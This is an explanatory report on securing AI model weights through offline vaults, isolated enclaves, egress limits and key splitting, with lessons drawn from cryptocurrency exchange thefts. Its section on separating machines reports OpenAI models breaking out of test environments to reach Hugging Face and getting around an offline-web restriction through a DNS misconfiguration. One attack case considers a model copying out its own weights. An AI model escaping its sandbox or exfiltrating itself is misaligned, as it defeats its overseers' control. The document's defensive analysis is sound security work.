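# Partial isolation of AI model weights: offline vaults, isolated final training stages and limits on outgoing data

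## What are model weights, and what does partial isolation mean?

Partial isolation means disconnecting some of the machines or files that hold an AI model's weights from outside networks, while the rest of the developer's operation stays connected. It is meant to protect the model from theft and tampering. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model consists of these weights and its architecture, a much shorter description of how the numbers fit together. Anyone with a full copy of the model can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them.

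The American policy research organization RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and engineering, while a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and hardware to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated that running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. Weights are also easier to guard than research ideas. A developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas a short conversation can give a technique away (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

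### From the first training step to the users

A model begins as an architecture whose weights are random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the training software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict each next token and measures how far off the predictions were. The software then uses that error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have reduced the error. Another piece of software, the optimizer, uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with new text a very large number of times. Throughout this process, the weights are held in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one chip, so its weights are split across several.

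Chips fail during long training runs, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint to storage, from which training can resume. A run produces many checkpoints, and the late ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Generating rollouts requires running the model, so in a large RL run some machines typically hold a copy of the weights for generating rollouts while others hold a copy for computing updates, and the second group repeatedly sends new weights to the first.

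Researchers load base models and checkpoints for their own experiments. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centers.

The last stage is inference, when the trained model runs to produce outputs. The developer copies the finished weights to serving machines, often in several places. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay on the server. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, however, a separate organization holds a copy of the weights. RAND therefore distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and on-premises use.

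The number of copies matters more to partial isolation than to almost any other defense. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal weights, and notes that one such copy is enough for a theft even where security is otherwise comprehensive. Locking away the finished model therefore does little good if the developer forgets a checkpoint from late in training on a research cluster.

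### How large the files are

The size of a copy determines how long a thief needs to move it. Take as a reference model one with 1 trillion parameters (here another word for weights). At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter the file comes to

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB.

Developers can round the numbers further for inference. At 8 bits per parameter the same model takes up 1 TB.

A full training checkpoint is several times larger. Most of the arithmetic in training runs on 16-bit numbers, but the software also keeps a master copy of the weights at 32 bits, because, as *GoCkpt* (2025) explains, the update step needs the extra precision to stay stable. Adam, a widely used optimizer, adds two running statistics for every parameter: the average of its recent gradients (the momentum) and a measure of their spread (the variance), each at 32 bits. The standard count comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on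 fitting very large models into memory. Per parameter it gives

2 (16-bit weights) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (momentum) + 4 (variance) = 14 bytes,

or 14 TB for the reference model. The gradients occupy 2 more bytes while training runs, which makes 16 in memory, but the software recomputes them at every step and has no need to save them. Spreading the load over thousands of chips changes each chip's share and leaves the total alone, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes.

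The 14 TB figure is conventional, and a developer can make the checkpoint smaller. Leaving out the 16-bit weights, which can be restored by rounding the master copy, reduces it to 12 TB. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cut the memory that a common variant of Adam needs from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, and report checkpoints less than half the usual size with no loss of model quality. At that ratio, the reference checkpoint would be under 7 TB.

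The difference hardly matters for security. The optimizer's data let someone resume the same training run where it stopped, but a thief who wants to use or fine-tune the model doesn't need them. The thief has to copy only 2 TB, or 1 TB if an 8-bit version is accessible. An ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second transfers 2 TB in about four and a half hours, and a portable drive can hold that much.

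### Ways of separating machines

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. Data can cross it only when someone carries the data on a drive or opens a connection for the purpose. This is the strongest form of separation in common use, but it can be breached. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a method of attack, since anything people bring in can contain malicious code.

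A one-way link is a step weaker. Hardware passes data in a single direction, for example through an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If data can only enter, an attacker can still send in harmful code but cannot pull the weights out through the link. A link that only lets data leave, such as a feed of security logs, makes tampering from outside harder but does not protect against theft.

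Logical separation leaves the machines physically connected and uses software to keep them apart, such as firewalls, access permissions, and virtual machines, which confine a program to a simulated computer. It is cheap and flexible, but it works only if every rule is correct and the software has no exploitable flaw. OpenAI's separation failed twice in 2026. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment that, according to OpenAI (2026), gave them no direct internet access. The company removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models and gave them a stored copy of the web to practice on. On September 20 a model found a way around this restriction too, through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents look for more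 holes. According to its October 23 statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) carries in full, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit unnoticed, but they did find previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and a way for agents to signal to one another through the hardware.

The offline web restricts what OpenAI's models can reach, whereas an air gap would also cut off staff who work with those models remotely.

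An egress limit leaves the connection open in both directions but caps how much data can leave in a given time. An attacker who compromises the software enforcing a cap can remove it, but a cap built into the link's hardware still limits an attacker who controls every machine behind it. Even a hardware cap protects only large files. At 10 GB a day, sending out the 2 TB reference model would take 200 days, but a password or a page of research notes would take almost no time. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

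### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether any of these measures is enough depends on the attacker. RAND used interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts to define five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably withstand the attacker class with the same number. RAND also collected 38 methods of attack and proposed a benchmark for each level, which lists security measures to add to those of the level below. The table shows the size of each class's operation and the parts of each benchmark that cover where weights are stored and how they can leave. The operation sizes come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

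| Level | Attacker | Scale of the operation | What the benchmark adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Weights stay inside the organization; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Central storage; staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard |
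| SL4 | Ordinary operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Isolated storage; limits on output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

For SL5, the strictest level in its framework, RAND asks for complete network isolation of weights "except for production use", because a model that serves customers has to be reachable. Even SL5 therefore describes a partly isolated operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In an informal estimate from May 2025, now well over a year old, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

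RAND offers the benchmarks as rough calibration and states explicitly that they are not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. One view was that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and another was that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Six attack cases

The attacker classes rank adversaries by resources. Judging a partial measure also requires knowing the attacker's position and goal, and six cases cover most possibilities.

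- An outsider reaches storage. The attacker steals a password or finds a misconfigured server and copies files that nobody is using at that moment. Encryption helps here, provided that the keys are somewhere else.
- An outsider controls serving machines. To run a model, a machine needs its weights in usable form, so encryption of the stored file no longer protects them from someone who has taken the machine over. What remains is control over the way out.
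- An insider has research access. This person can load the weights legitimately, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some of them held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens; others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.
- A state gains physical access. RAND's list runs from implanted devices and the interception of electromagnetic emissions to armed break-ins and military takeover. Network separation of any kind is beside the point when the attacker can carry off the drives.
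- A model copies itself out. A running model does not automatically have access to the file of its own weights; it would have to gain control of a machine that does, and then find a route to the outside. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force, class this as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first version contains no measures specific to it. The two OpenAI incidents make the second half of the sequence credible. In neither did OpenAI report that a model had taken its weights along.
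- A saboteur alters the weights. The aim is to damage the model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off.

Sabotage falls outside RAND's 2024 framework, which deals only with theft, copying and imitation. A saboteur needs to get only a small amount of data in, so an egress limit doesn't prevent the attack. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). In the reference model, that share would be 200 million parameters, or 400 MB at 16 bits each. The experiment exploited a memory component that only some newer models have, so the figure may not apply to others. Cryptographic signatures are a better defense than an egress limit because they let a developer confirm that a file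 is identical to the one it saved, which testing the model's behavior can't do. In a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime, because it costs them nothing in peacetime.

### The partial options

An offline vault keeps finished weights and checkpoints in storage that is never connected to a network, or is connected only during controlled transfers. A weight enclave puts every machine with direct access to the weights in a separate part of the network that has few, closely guarded connections to the rest. An egress limit restricts outgoing data from the enclave or from individual machines, so that removing a full copy of the weights would take long enough to be impractical or to be noticed. A developer can also pretrain on connected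 machines and run only the final stage of training on isolated ones, or isolate only its most capable models.

Developers look for something short of full isolation because full isolation would make research harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) includes remarks by an OpenAI security engineer, who argued that thousands of researchers build and test training environments that draw on many connected tools, and by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who argued that disconnecting the data centers would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI says that even tightening the security of research environments that stay connected has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

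## Can finished weights and checkpoints be kept offline?

Some finished weights and checkpoints can be kept offline, depending mainly on how soon someone will need a copy again. This varies widely among the copies a developer holds.

| Copy | When someone needs it again | Can it go into an offline vault? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint of a running job | Within minutes or hours, at the next failure | No |
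| Older checkpoints | Rarely, once the team has evaluated them | Yes, unless the developer deletes them |
| Finished but unreleased model | Daily while staff test, retrain or use it | Only before or after that work |
| Retired model | Perhaps never | Yes |
| Model in service | Constantly | No, although a duplicate can |

### Checkpoints of a running job

The latest checkpoint has to stay close to the training machines because large runs often fail. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were for maintenance or deliberate changes. The chips work in lockstep, so a single faulty one can force the whole run to restart from its last checkpoint.

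Larger clusters fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would fail about every 18 minutes. Restarting the full job took up to 10 minutes even after a good deal of engineering, so the share of time left for training is

(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%.

If fetching the checkpoint from a vault added 8 minutes to each restart, that share would fall to zero.

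They divide the chips into replicas, each of which holds the complete model and trains on its own portion of the data. When a chip fails, only its replica stops, and that replica then copies the current state from the other replicas' chips within tens of seconds. This raises the share of useful time to 80%, and most recoveries no longer depend on stored checkpoints. But the run keeps several full copies of the weights in working memory, and Meta's design places them in different data centers.

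Small clusters fail less often, so slow restarts would be practical there. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on the 504-chip cluster behind the Solar Open model, about one every three days. An extra two hours per restart would take up less than 3% of that run's time. But keeping the latest checkpoint offline would protect very little while the training job is still connected, because the chips hold nearly the same weights in memory throughout the run.

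Developers build fast storage for these files. Meta's system for Llama 3 could sustain 2 TB per second, enough to save the 14 TB reference checkpoint in seven seconds. Saves on the Solar Open cluster averaged 40 GB per second, 16% of the storage's maximum write speed of 250 GB per second. At 40 GB per second, saving 14 TB would take about six minutes. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), large files and limited storage network capacity keep teams from saving more often.

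### Older checkpoints and finished models

DeepSeek's training cluster typically saves a checkpoint every five minutes (*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024)). At that pace, training the reference model would produce 288 checkpoints a day, or about 4 PB, which would fill the 240 PB of storage Meta had for Llama 3 in two months. Developers therefore have to thin out their checkpoints anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the last three and deleting the rest automatically. ByteCheckpoint, a storage system described in *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), moves checkpoints from fast drives to slower hard disks once the team has evaluated them and training shows no anomalies.

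That move is a natural time to send a checkpoint to a vault, since the team has already accepted slower access to it. The main reason to keep such a checkpoint is that damage may be discovered late. On a run with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical errors or silently corrupted data, and tracing the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. A team that finds such a fault needs a checkpoint from before it appeared and can usually wait an hour for one.

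Some older checkpoints are still in use, however. Meta produced the final pretrained Llama 3 model by averaging several checkpoints from the end of pretraining, so those had to stay available until the averaging was done. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) notes that researchers also frequently load stored checkpoints to start fine-tuning. Deleting a checkpoint that nobody will want again is more secure than keeping it in a vault and costs less.

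A finished but unreleased model usually can't go offline, because staff are still testing it, training it further or using it internally, all of which require live copies. It can go offline if the developer postpones or cancels the release and stops that work too. Retired models are the easiest to keep offline, because no customer is waiting for them and a day's delay in retrieving them does no harm. A model in service can't go offline, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes isolating the machines that serve it, which is a form of enclave.

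### How a vault works

A workable procedure can combine RAND's rules for copying and storing weights with ordinary practice for offline backups.

1. Several people approve the copy. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants one of them to be a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, and would let no more than 20 people make full copies at all.
2. A staging machine with no outside connection reads the file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Staff sign the hash and keep it apart from the file, since an intruder who could reach both could replace both.
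3. The machine encrypts the file with a new random key of 256 bits, which is RAND's minimum from SL2 upwards. It also computes a hash of the encrypted version, so that staff can check the stored file later without decrypting it.
4. The machine splits the key into shares, hands one to each custodian and erases the original.
5. Two people write the encrypted file to disks or tapes, read it back to compare the hash, disconnect the media and lock them away, preferably at two sites. At SL5, RAND would allow nobody to work with the weights alone, whatever their rank.
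6. Staff delete the copies that remain on connected machines and search the network for forgotten ones. Without this step the vault is only a backup.
7. Staff check the hashes at regular intervals and move the data to newer media before the old hardware wears out.

To return a model to service, the custodians follow the steps in reverse. They obtain the approvals, combine their shares on an offline machine, decrypt the file and compare its hash with the signed record. The file goes to the research or serving machines only after this check. Once a live copy is there, the vault no longer protects the model from theft.

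The storage media have to be physically disconnected. IBM's *What is an air gap backup?* also counts logical separation as an air gap, including cloud services that rely on it, but says this is easier to attack than disconnected media, though more convenient. It adds that offline devices may be wired to one another, but none is air-gapped if an outsider can reach any of them.

### Splitting the key

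If one person holds the key, that person can steal the model or permanently lose access to it. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both risks. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five custodians each hold a share. Any three can rebuild the key, but two together learn nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. The software treats the key as a number, say 42, and chooses two random numbers, say 5 and 2, to form the curve

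f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x².

The five custodians receive f(1) = 49, f(2) = 60, f(3) = 75, f(4) = 94 and f(5) = 117. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Any three custodians can work out the curve and read off its value at zero. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the calculation comes down to

3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42.

Two custodians can draw a parabola through their points for any key they guess. The size of the shares would still reveal something about the key if the system used ordinary whole numbers, as this example does. Real systems therefore calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible key equally likely to anyone with only two shares.

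Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of losing a share over some period, independently of the others. With a single key holder, the chance of losing the model would be 5%. In the 3-of-5 scheme, at least three shares would have to go missing, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. The same arithmetic applies to custodians whom an attacker bribes or threatens, two methods on RAND's list of attacks. It stops applying if the five report to the same manager or keep their shares in the same building, because then one event can affect all of them.

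At SL5, RAND wants no alternative way to recover a lost key, so losing the key means losing the data. Threshold sharing makes this rule more practical because the key can still be rebuilt after two shares are lost, without a back door. The key is still vulnerable when three custodians combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one machine. That machine should be offline, and staff should wipe it afterwards.

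### How long the transfers take

One current tape drive can write about 400 MB per second, while each machine in DeepSeek's cluster saves checkpoints at roughly 10 GB per second.

| Reference model | At 400 MB/s | At 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, 1 TB | 42 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 16-bit weights, 2 TB | 83 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 9.7 hours | 23 minutes |

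*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for the checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters. That is 14 bytes per parameter, the same ratio used for the 14 TB figure here. Reading the copy back to check it roughly doubles the copying times, while using several drives in parallel divides them by the number of drives.

These copying times hardly matter for a retired model, and gathering the approvals and custodians will probably take longer than the copying. A developer that only wants to run the model again can store the 2 TB of weights without the optimizer's data. But for a training job on 100,000 chips, even the faster transfer of a full checkpoint takes longer than the 18 minutes between failures.

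### Theft, deletion and tampering

The number of copies affects theft and deletion in opposite ways. A thief needs only one copy, whereas someone who wants to destroy the model has to reach every copy. Let p be the chance that someone steals a given copy within a year, and q the chance that someone or something destroys it. If the copies are independent, then for n copies

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

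P(loss) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If ten live copies each have an independent 1% risk of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.6%. Adding an eleventh copy in a perfect vault leaves that chance at 9.6%, so a vault does not protect a model that is also in service from theft. Deleting eight of the live copies lowers the chance of theft to 2.0%. In practice the risks are not independent. One stolen administrator's password may open all ten copies, and then deleting eight helps much less than calculated here.

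A copy in the vault helps protect against losing the model, however many live copies there are. If that copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed, it cuts the risk of losing the model to a hundredth of what it would be without the vault. The most likely threat is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or deletes an organization's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Even older models were expensive to train. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

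A vault also helps against tampering, because it preserves a copy that nobody can alter over the network. If the developer suspects that someone has changed the weights on a serving machine, it can compare the weights' hash with the signed record and restore the original. However, a matching hash shows only that the weights are the same as those put in the vault. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the vaulted copy will contain it too.

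Developers that worry only about deletion and tampering can use immutable storage, which is cheaper. It lets users write a file once and read it as often as they like, but blocks changes and deletion, either for a fixed period or forever. IBM points out that such storage may well be connected to a network, so an intruder who can read the file can still steal it.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

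RAND's advice on copies follows the same logic, and most of it applies long before a developer builds a vault. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which it calls a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Researchers may still copy weights to other servers, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, for example one each for training, research and production, and employees can't freely make more copies. RAND sets no maximum number, which is sensible because the number of serving sites varies so much between developers.

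RAND also suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server as a decoy. No employee would have a reason to open the file, so any access would raise an alarm. Many experts doubt that such traps work. Decoys should at least work better in an organization that has centralized its real copies, because an unexplained file of weights is unusual there and staff have little reason to look for one.

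OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes central storage of this kind, though not a vault. Researchers needed approval from several people to reach storage that held weights, and their access expired unless they renewed it. Private links connected the storage to OpenAI's research environment, reducing its exposure to the internet. These measures reduce the number of people who can copy a file at any one time. But an attacker who takes over the account of someone with valid access can still read the weights, which they could not do if the weights belonged to a retired model kept on a disconnected tape. OpenAI has changed its security considerably since publishing this description.

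### Would a vault have stopped the known leaks?

In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. By early March someone had posted the files for anyone to download. An offline vault at Meta would not have prevented the leak, because it came from copies that Meta had chosen to share.

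Similarly, a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Keeping Mistral's own copy offline would not have secured the customer's copy. For the same reason, retiring a model achieves little while other organizations still hold its weights.

In both cases the developer could have kept the weights and let outsiders use the model over the internet. OpenAI described such a policy in an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, and that others could reach its most capable models only through its online interface. Even under that policy, both companies had to protect the same weights.

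An offline vault is meant to stop a different kind of attack, in which an outsider reaches stored data through the network. RAND's examples include the breach of LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords. The intruder first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. From there the intruder got into a store of corporate passwords that the employee could open remotely. A similar attack could reach a developer's retired models if employees had remote access to the storage. If the models were in an offline vault, the intruder would have to enter the building or interfere with a transfer.

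The most capable states can get a person into an offline site. RAND cites a report that the operation behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB drive. But the sabotage only required bringing in a small program. Someone stealing the reference model from a vault would also have to carry out 2 TB, and would still need three custodians' key shares to read it.

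## What does cryptocurrency custody show about offline vaults?

Cryptocurrency exchanges have used offline vaults for years to protect coins from thieves, including state agencies. Their record suggests that offline storage usually protects what stays inside it, and that attackers instead target withdrawals, through the people who approve them, the screens those people read and the software that carries them out. A developer that keeps model weights in a vault should expect the same kinds of attack. But it can't limit its losses by keeping only a small part of the model online, as an exchange can with its coins.

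### Keys, wallets and signatures

A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It records how many coins belong to each address. The owner of an address holds its private key, a secret number typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. To make a payment, the owner computes a signature from the key and the transaction details, and the computers can check this signature without knowing the key. Anyone who learns the key can therefore spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the payment.

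A wallet stores keys, while the coins exist only as entries in the ledger. In a hot wallet, online systems can use the key, so software can pay out withdrawals at any hour. In a cold wallet, the key stays on an offline device. Staff take each transaction to the device to be signed, then carry the signature back to a connected computer. Warm wallets lie in between. For example, the key may be online, but a person has to approve each payment.

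Customers usually withdraw only a small part of their coins at a time, so most keys can stay offline. Ng's *Crypto exchanges tout cold storage ratios after Binance attack* reports that Coinbase, the American exchange, continually moves its surplus into cold (offline) storage. This arrangement causes problems when many customers withdraw at once. Binance, the world's largest exchange, paid out $4.65 billion in the first nine and a half hours after it reopened withdrawals following a theft in 2026. The Block's *Binance* puts the outflow, net of deposits, at 2.1% of the exchange's assets. An exchange with only 1% online would have had to open its vault during that rush.

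Exchanges also divide the authority to sign. A multi-signature wallet has several complete keys, and its funds can be spent only with signatures from enough of them, for example three out of five. Threshold signing gives the same protection with a single key that no one holds in full. Each custodian has a share of the key, as in the key splitting described for vaults, but uses it to compute part of a signature instead of handing it over.

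In Schnorr signatures, one of the kinds Bitcoin accepts, the central step multiplies the key by a number that depends on the transaction. Suppose that number is 10, the key is again 42, and the first three custodians hold the shares 49, 60 and 75. They compute

3 × 49 × 10 = 1,470

−3 × 60 × 10 = −1,800

1 × 75 × 10 = 750.

The sum is 420, which is 10 × 42, but no machine has held the number 42. Each custodian also adds a fresh random number to its result to hide its share, and the total of these random numbers becomes part of the signature.

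### How much exchanges keep offline

After the Binance theft, several exchanges published the share of their assets in cold storage. The Block's *Coinbase says 99% of customer assets sit in cold storage* (2026) reports Coinbase's statement, and Ng collected the other exchanges' figures.

| Exchange | Share in cold storage | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | More than 99% | November 4, 2026 |
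| Upbit (South Korea) | 99.17% | September 2026 |
| OKX | More than 95% | September 18, 2026 |
| Bithumb (South Korea) | 94.76% | End of September 2026 |
| Gate | 88.26% | November 2026 |
| GOPAX (South Korea) | 80.54% | End of September 2026 |

South Korean law requires exchanges to keep at least 80% of customers' deposits in cold wallets, which are offline, according to ZDNet Korea's *업비트, 인터넷 분리 콜드월렛 보관 비율 99%로 높인다*. Offline storage has also grown elsewhere. The data firm CryptoQuant found that cold wallets held about 36% of the exchange Bitcoin it tracked in January 2020 and 92.8% on November 4, 2026, as reported in Coin Insider's *Crypto Exchanges Hold 230,000 Bitcoin Outside Cold Storage*.

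Exchanges calculate the share of assets they keep in cold storage in different ways, and outsiders can't easily check their figures. Upbit reports that 0.83% of its assets are outside cold storage, where CryptoQuant located about 77,000 Bitcoin. If both figures were right, Upbit's total assets would be worth more than 9 million Bitcoin, about three times all the exchange Bitcoin CryptoQuant tracks. Either Upbit or CryptoQuant has misclassified some wallets, or they define cold storage differently.

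### Which layer failed

The simplest failure is keeping too much currency online. In January 2018, thieves emptied a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet, at the Tokyo exchange Coincheck and took about $530 million in the cryptocurrency NEM, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026).

Mt. Gox, another Tokyo exchange, also had an accounting problem. By its own figures, about 850,000 Bitcoin disappeared between 2011 and 2014. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* adds that the exchange found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet shortly after it filed for bankruptcy. It evidently didn't know how many coins it held, even though the public ledger recorded their every movement.

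On February 21, 2025, Bybit lost coins from a cold wallet when its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. At least three people had to sign through Safe{Wallet}, a service run by another company. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how, earlier that month, attackers tricked one of that company's developers, took over his computer and stole temporary passwords for the company's cloud account. They used this access to add a script aimed specifically at Bybit's wallet, according to an interim investigation covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

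The script changed what the signers saw, so they believed they were approving an ordinary payment. Their signatures instead gave the attackers' program control of the wallet, and it removed assets worth more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 Ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). Bybit said that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in to its systems. The offline keys worked as intended, and the right people gave all the required approvals.

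As with the custodians of a vault's key, requiring several signers helps only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three signers has a 10% chance of approving a false request. If they check it separately, the chance that all three approve is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If all three rely on the same falsified screen, it can be close to 10%, and adding a fourth signer would barely change it.

At Binance, the attackers took over the signing process itself. On October 29, 2026, they removed about $6.3 billion from the exchange's hot wallets, most of it in 20 minutes. Binance's incident report, summarized in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), traces the campaign to June, when a tampered software download infected an engineer's computer. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.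 In September they lured another employee with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to launch programs on Binance's servers, and the attackers used that permission nine days later to start the theft.

The tracing firm TRM Labs concluded that Binance's own system had signed the transfers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*, so the attackers didn't have to steal a key. Binance used a form of threshold signing, which divides a key into shares, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase Says Customer Funds Are Held in Cold Storage After Binance Hack*, but this offers little protection if the system that uses the shares accepts false orders.

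On Ethereum, the signing system approved a kind of authorization that lets a program control a wallet. The signature covered the network, the program's address and a serial number, but not a recipient or an amount. The serial number had to match the wallet's transaction count, which kept rising as customers made withdrawals, so the attackers obtained signatures for 50 consecutive numbers, one of which matched. They then took about $2.5 billion in a single transaction. Because the authorization stayed valid, they could also take new deposits until Binance revoked it almost four hours later.

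The FBI attributed both large thefts to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) and in an alert covered by Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea rejected the Binance accusation.

Cold storage itself can also fail. Starting on July 30, 2026, thieves took about $116 million in Bitcoin from owners of the Coldcard, a small device that generates and stores keys offline. A programming error from 2021 had made some of its keys easier to guess, reducing their strength from 128 bits to as little as 40, according to TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026). A computer making a million guesses per second could try all 1.1 trillion possibilities at 40 bits in about 13 days, but would need about 10²⁵ years at 128 bits. The thieves did not need to touch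 the devices, and updating the software did not fix existing keys.

### Where coins and weights differ

Investigators' and regulators' findings about these thefts concern cryptocurrency, so applying them to model weights is an inference. The inference is stronger for how attackers get in than for the damage they can do.

At 2 TB, the reference model is about 60 billion times the size of a private key. A thief can photograph a key but would need time to move the weights. However, a key's small size also lets exchanges use it inside an offline device, so that only a signature has to leave. A model runs only where its weights are, so unless the developer builds an offline data center around the vault, every use requires taking out a complete copy. Threshold methods would let custodians decrypt the file jointly without ever rebuilding the key, but the machines that run the model would still hold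 readable weights.

Coins can also be divided. If an exchange holds coins worth V and keeps a share h of them online, a thief who empties every hot wallet takes

loss = h × V.

Binance lost an estimated 4.4% of its assets, according to The Block's analysis, which is favorable to the exchange. According to the same analysis, the exchange WazirX lost nearly half of its reserves in an earlier theft, and Mt. Gox lost most of its Bitcoin. A small share can still be a large sum. Coinbase holds about $377 billion for its customers, according to CoinGape, so 1% would be almost $3.8 billion.

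For a model, the loss is V as soon as a thief takes one live copy. If a developer keeps 99 old checkpoints in a vault and one current model in service, 99% of its files are offline, but thieves would probably most want the current model.

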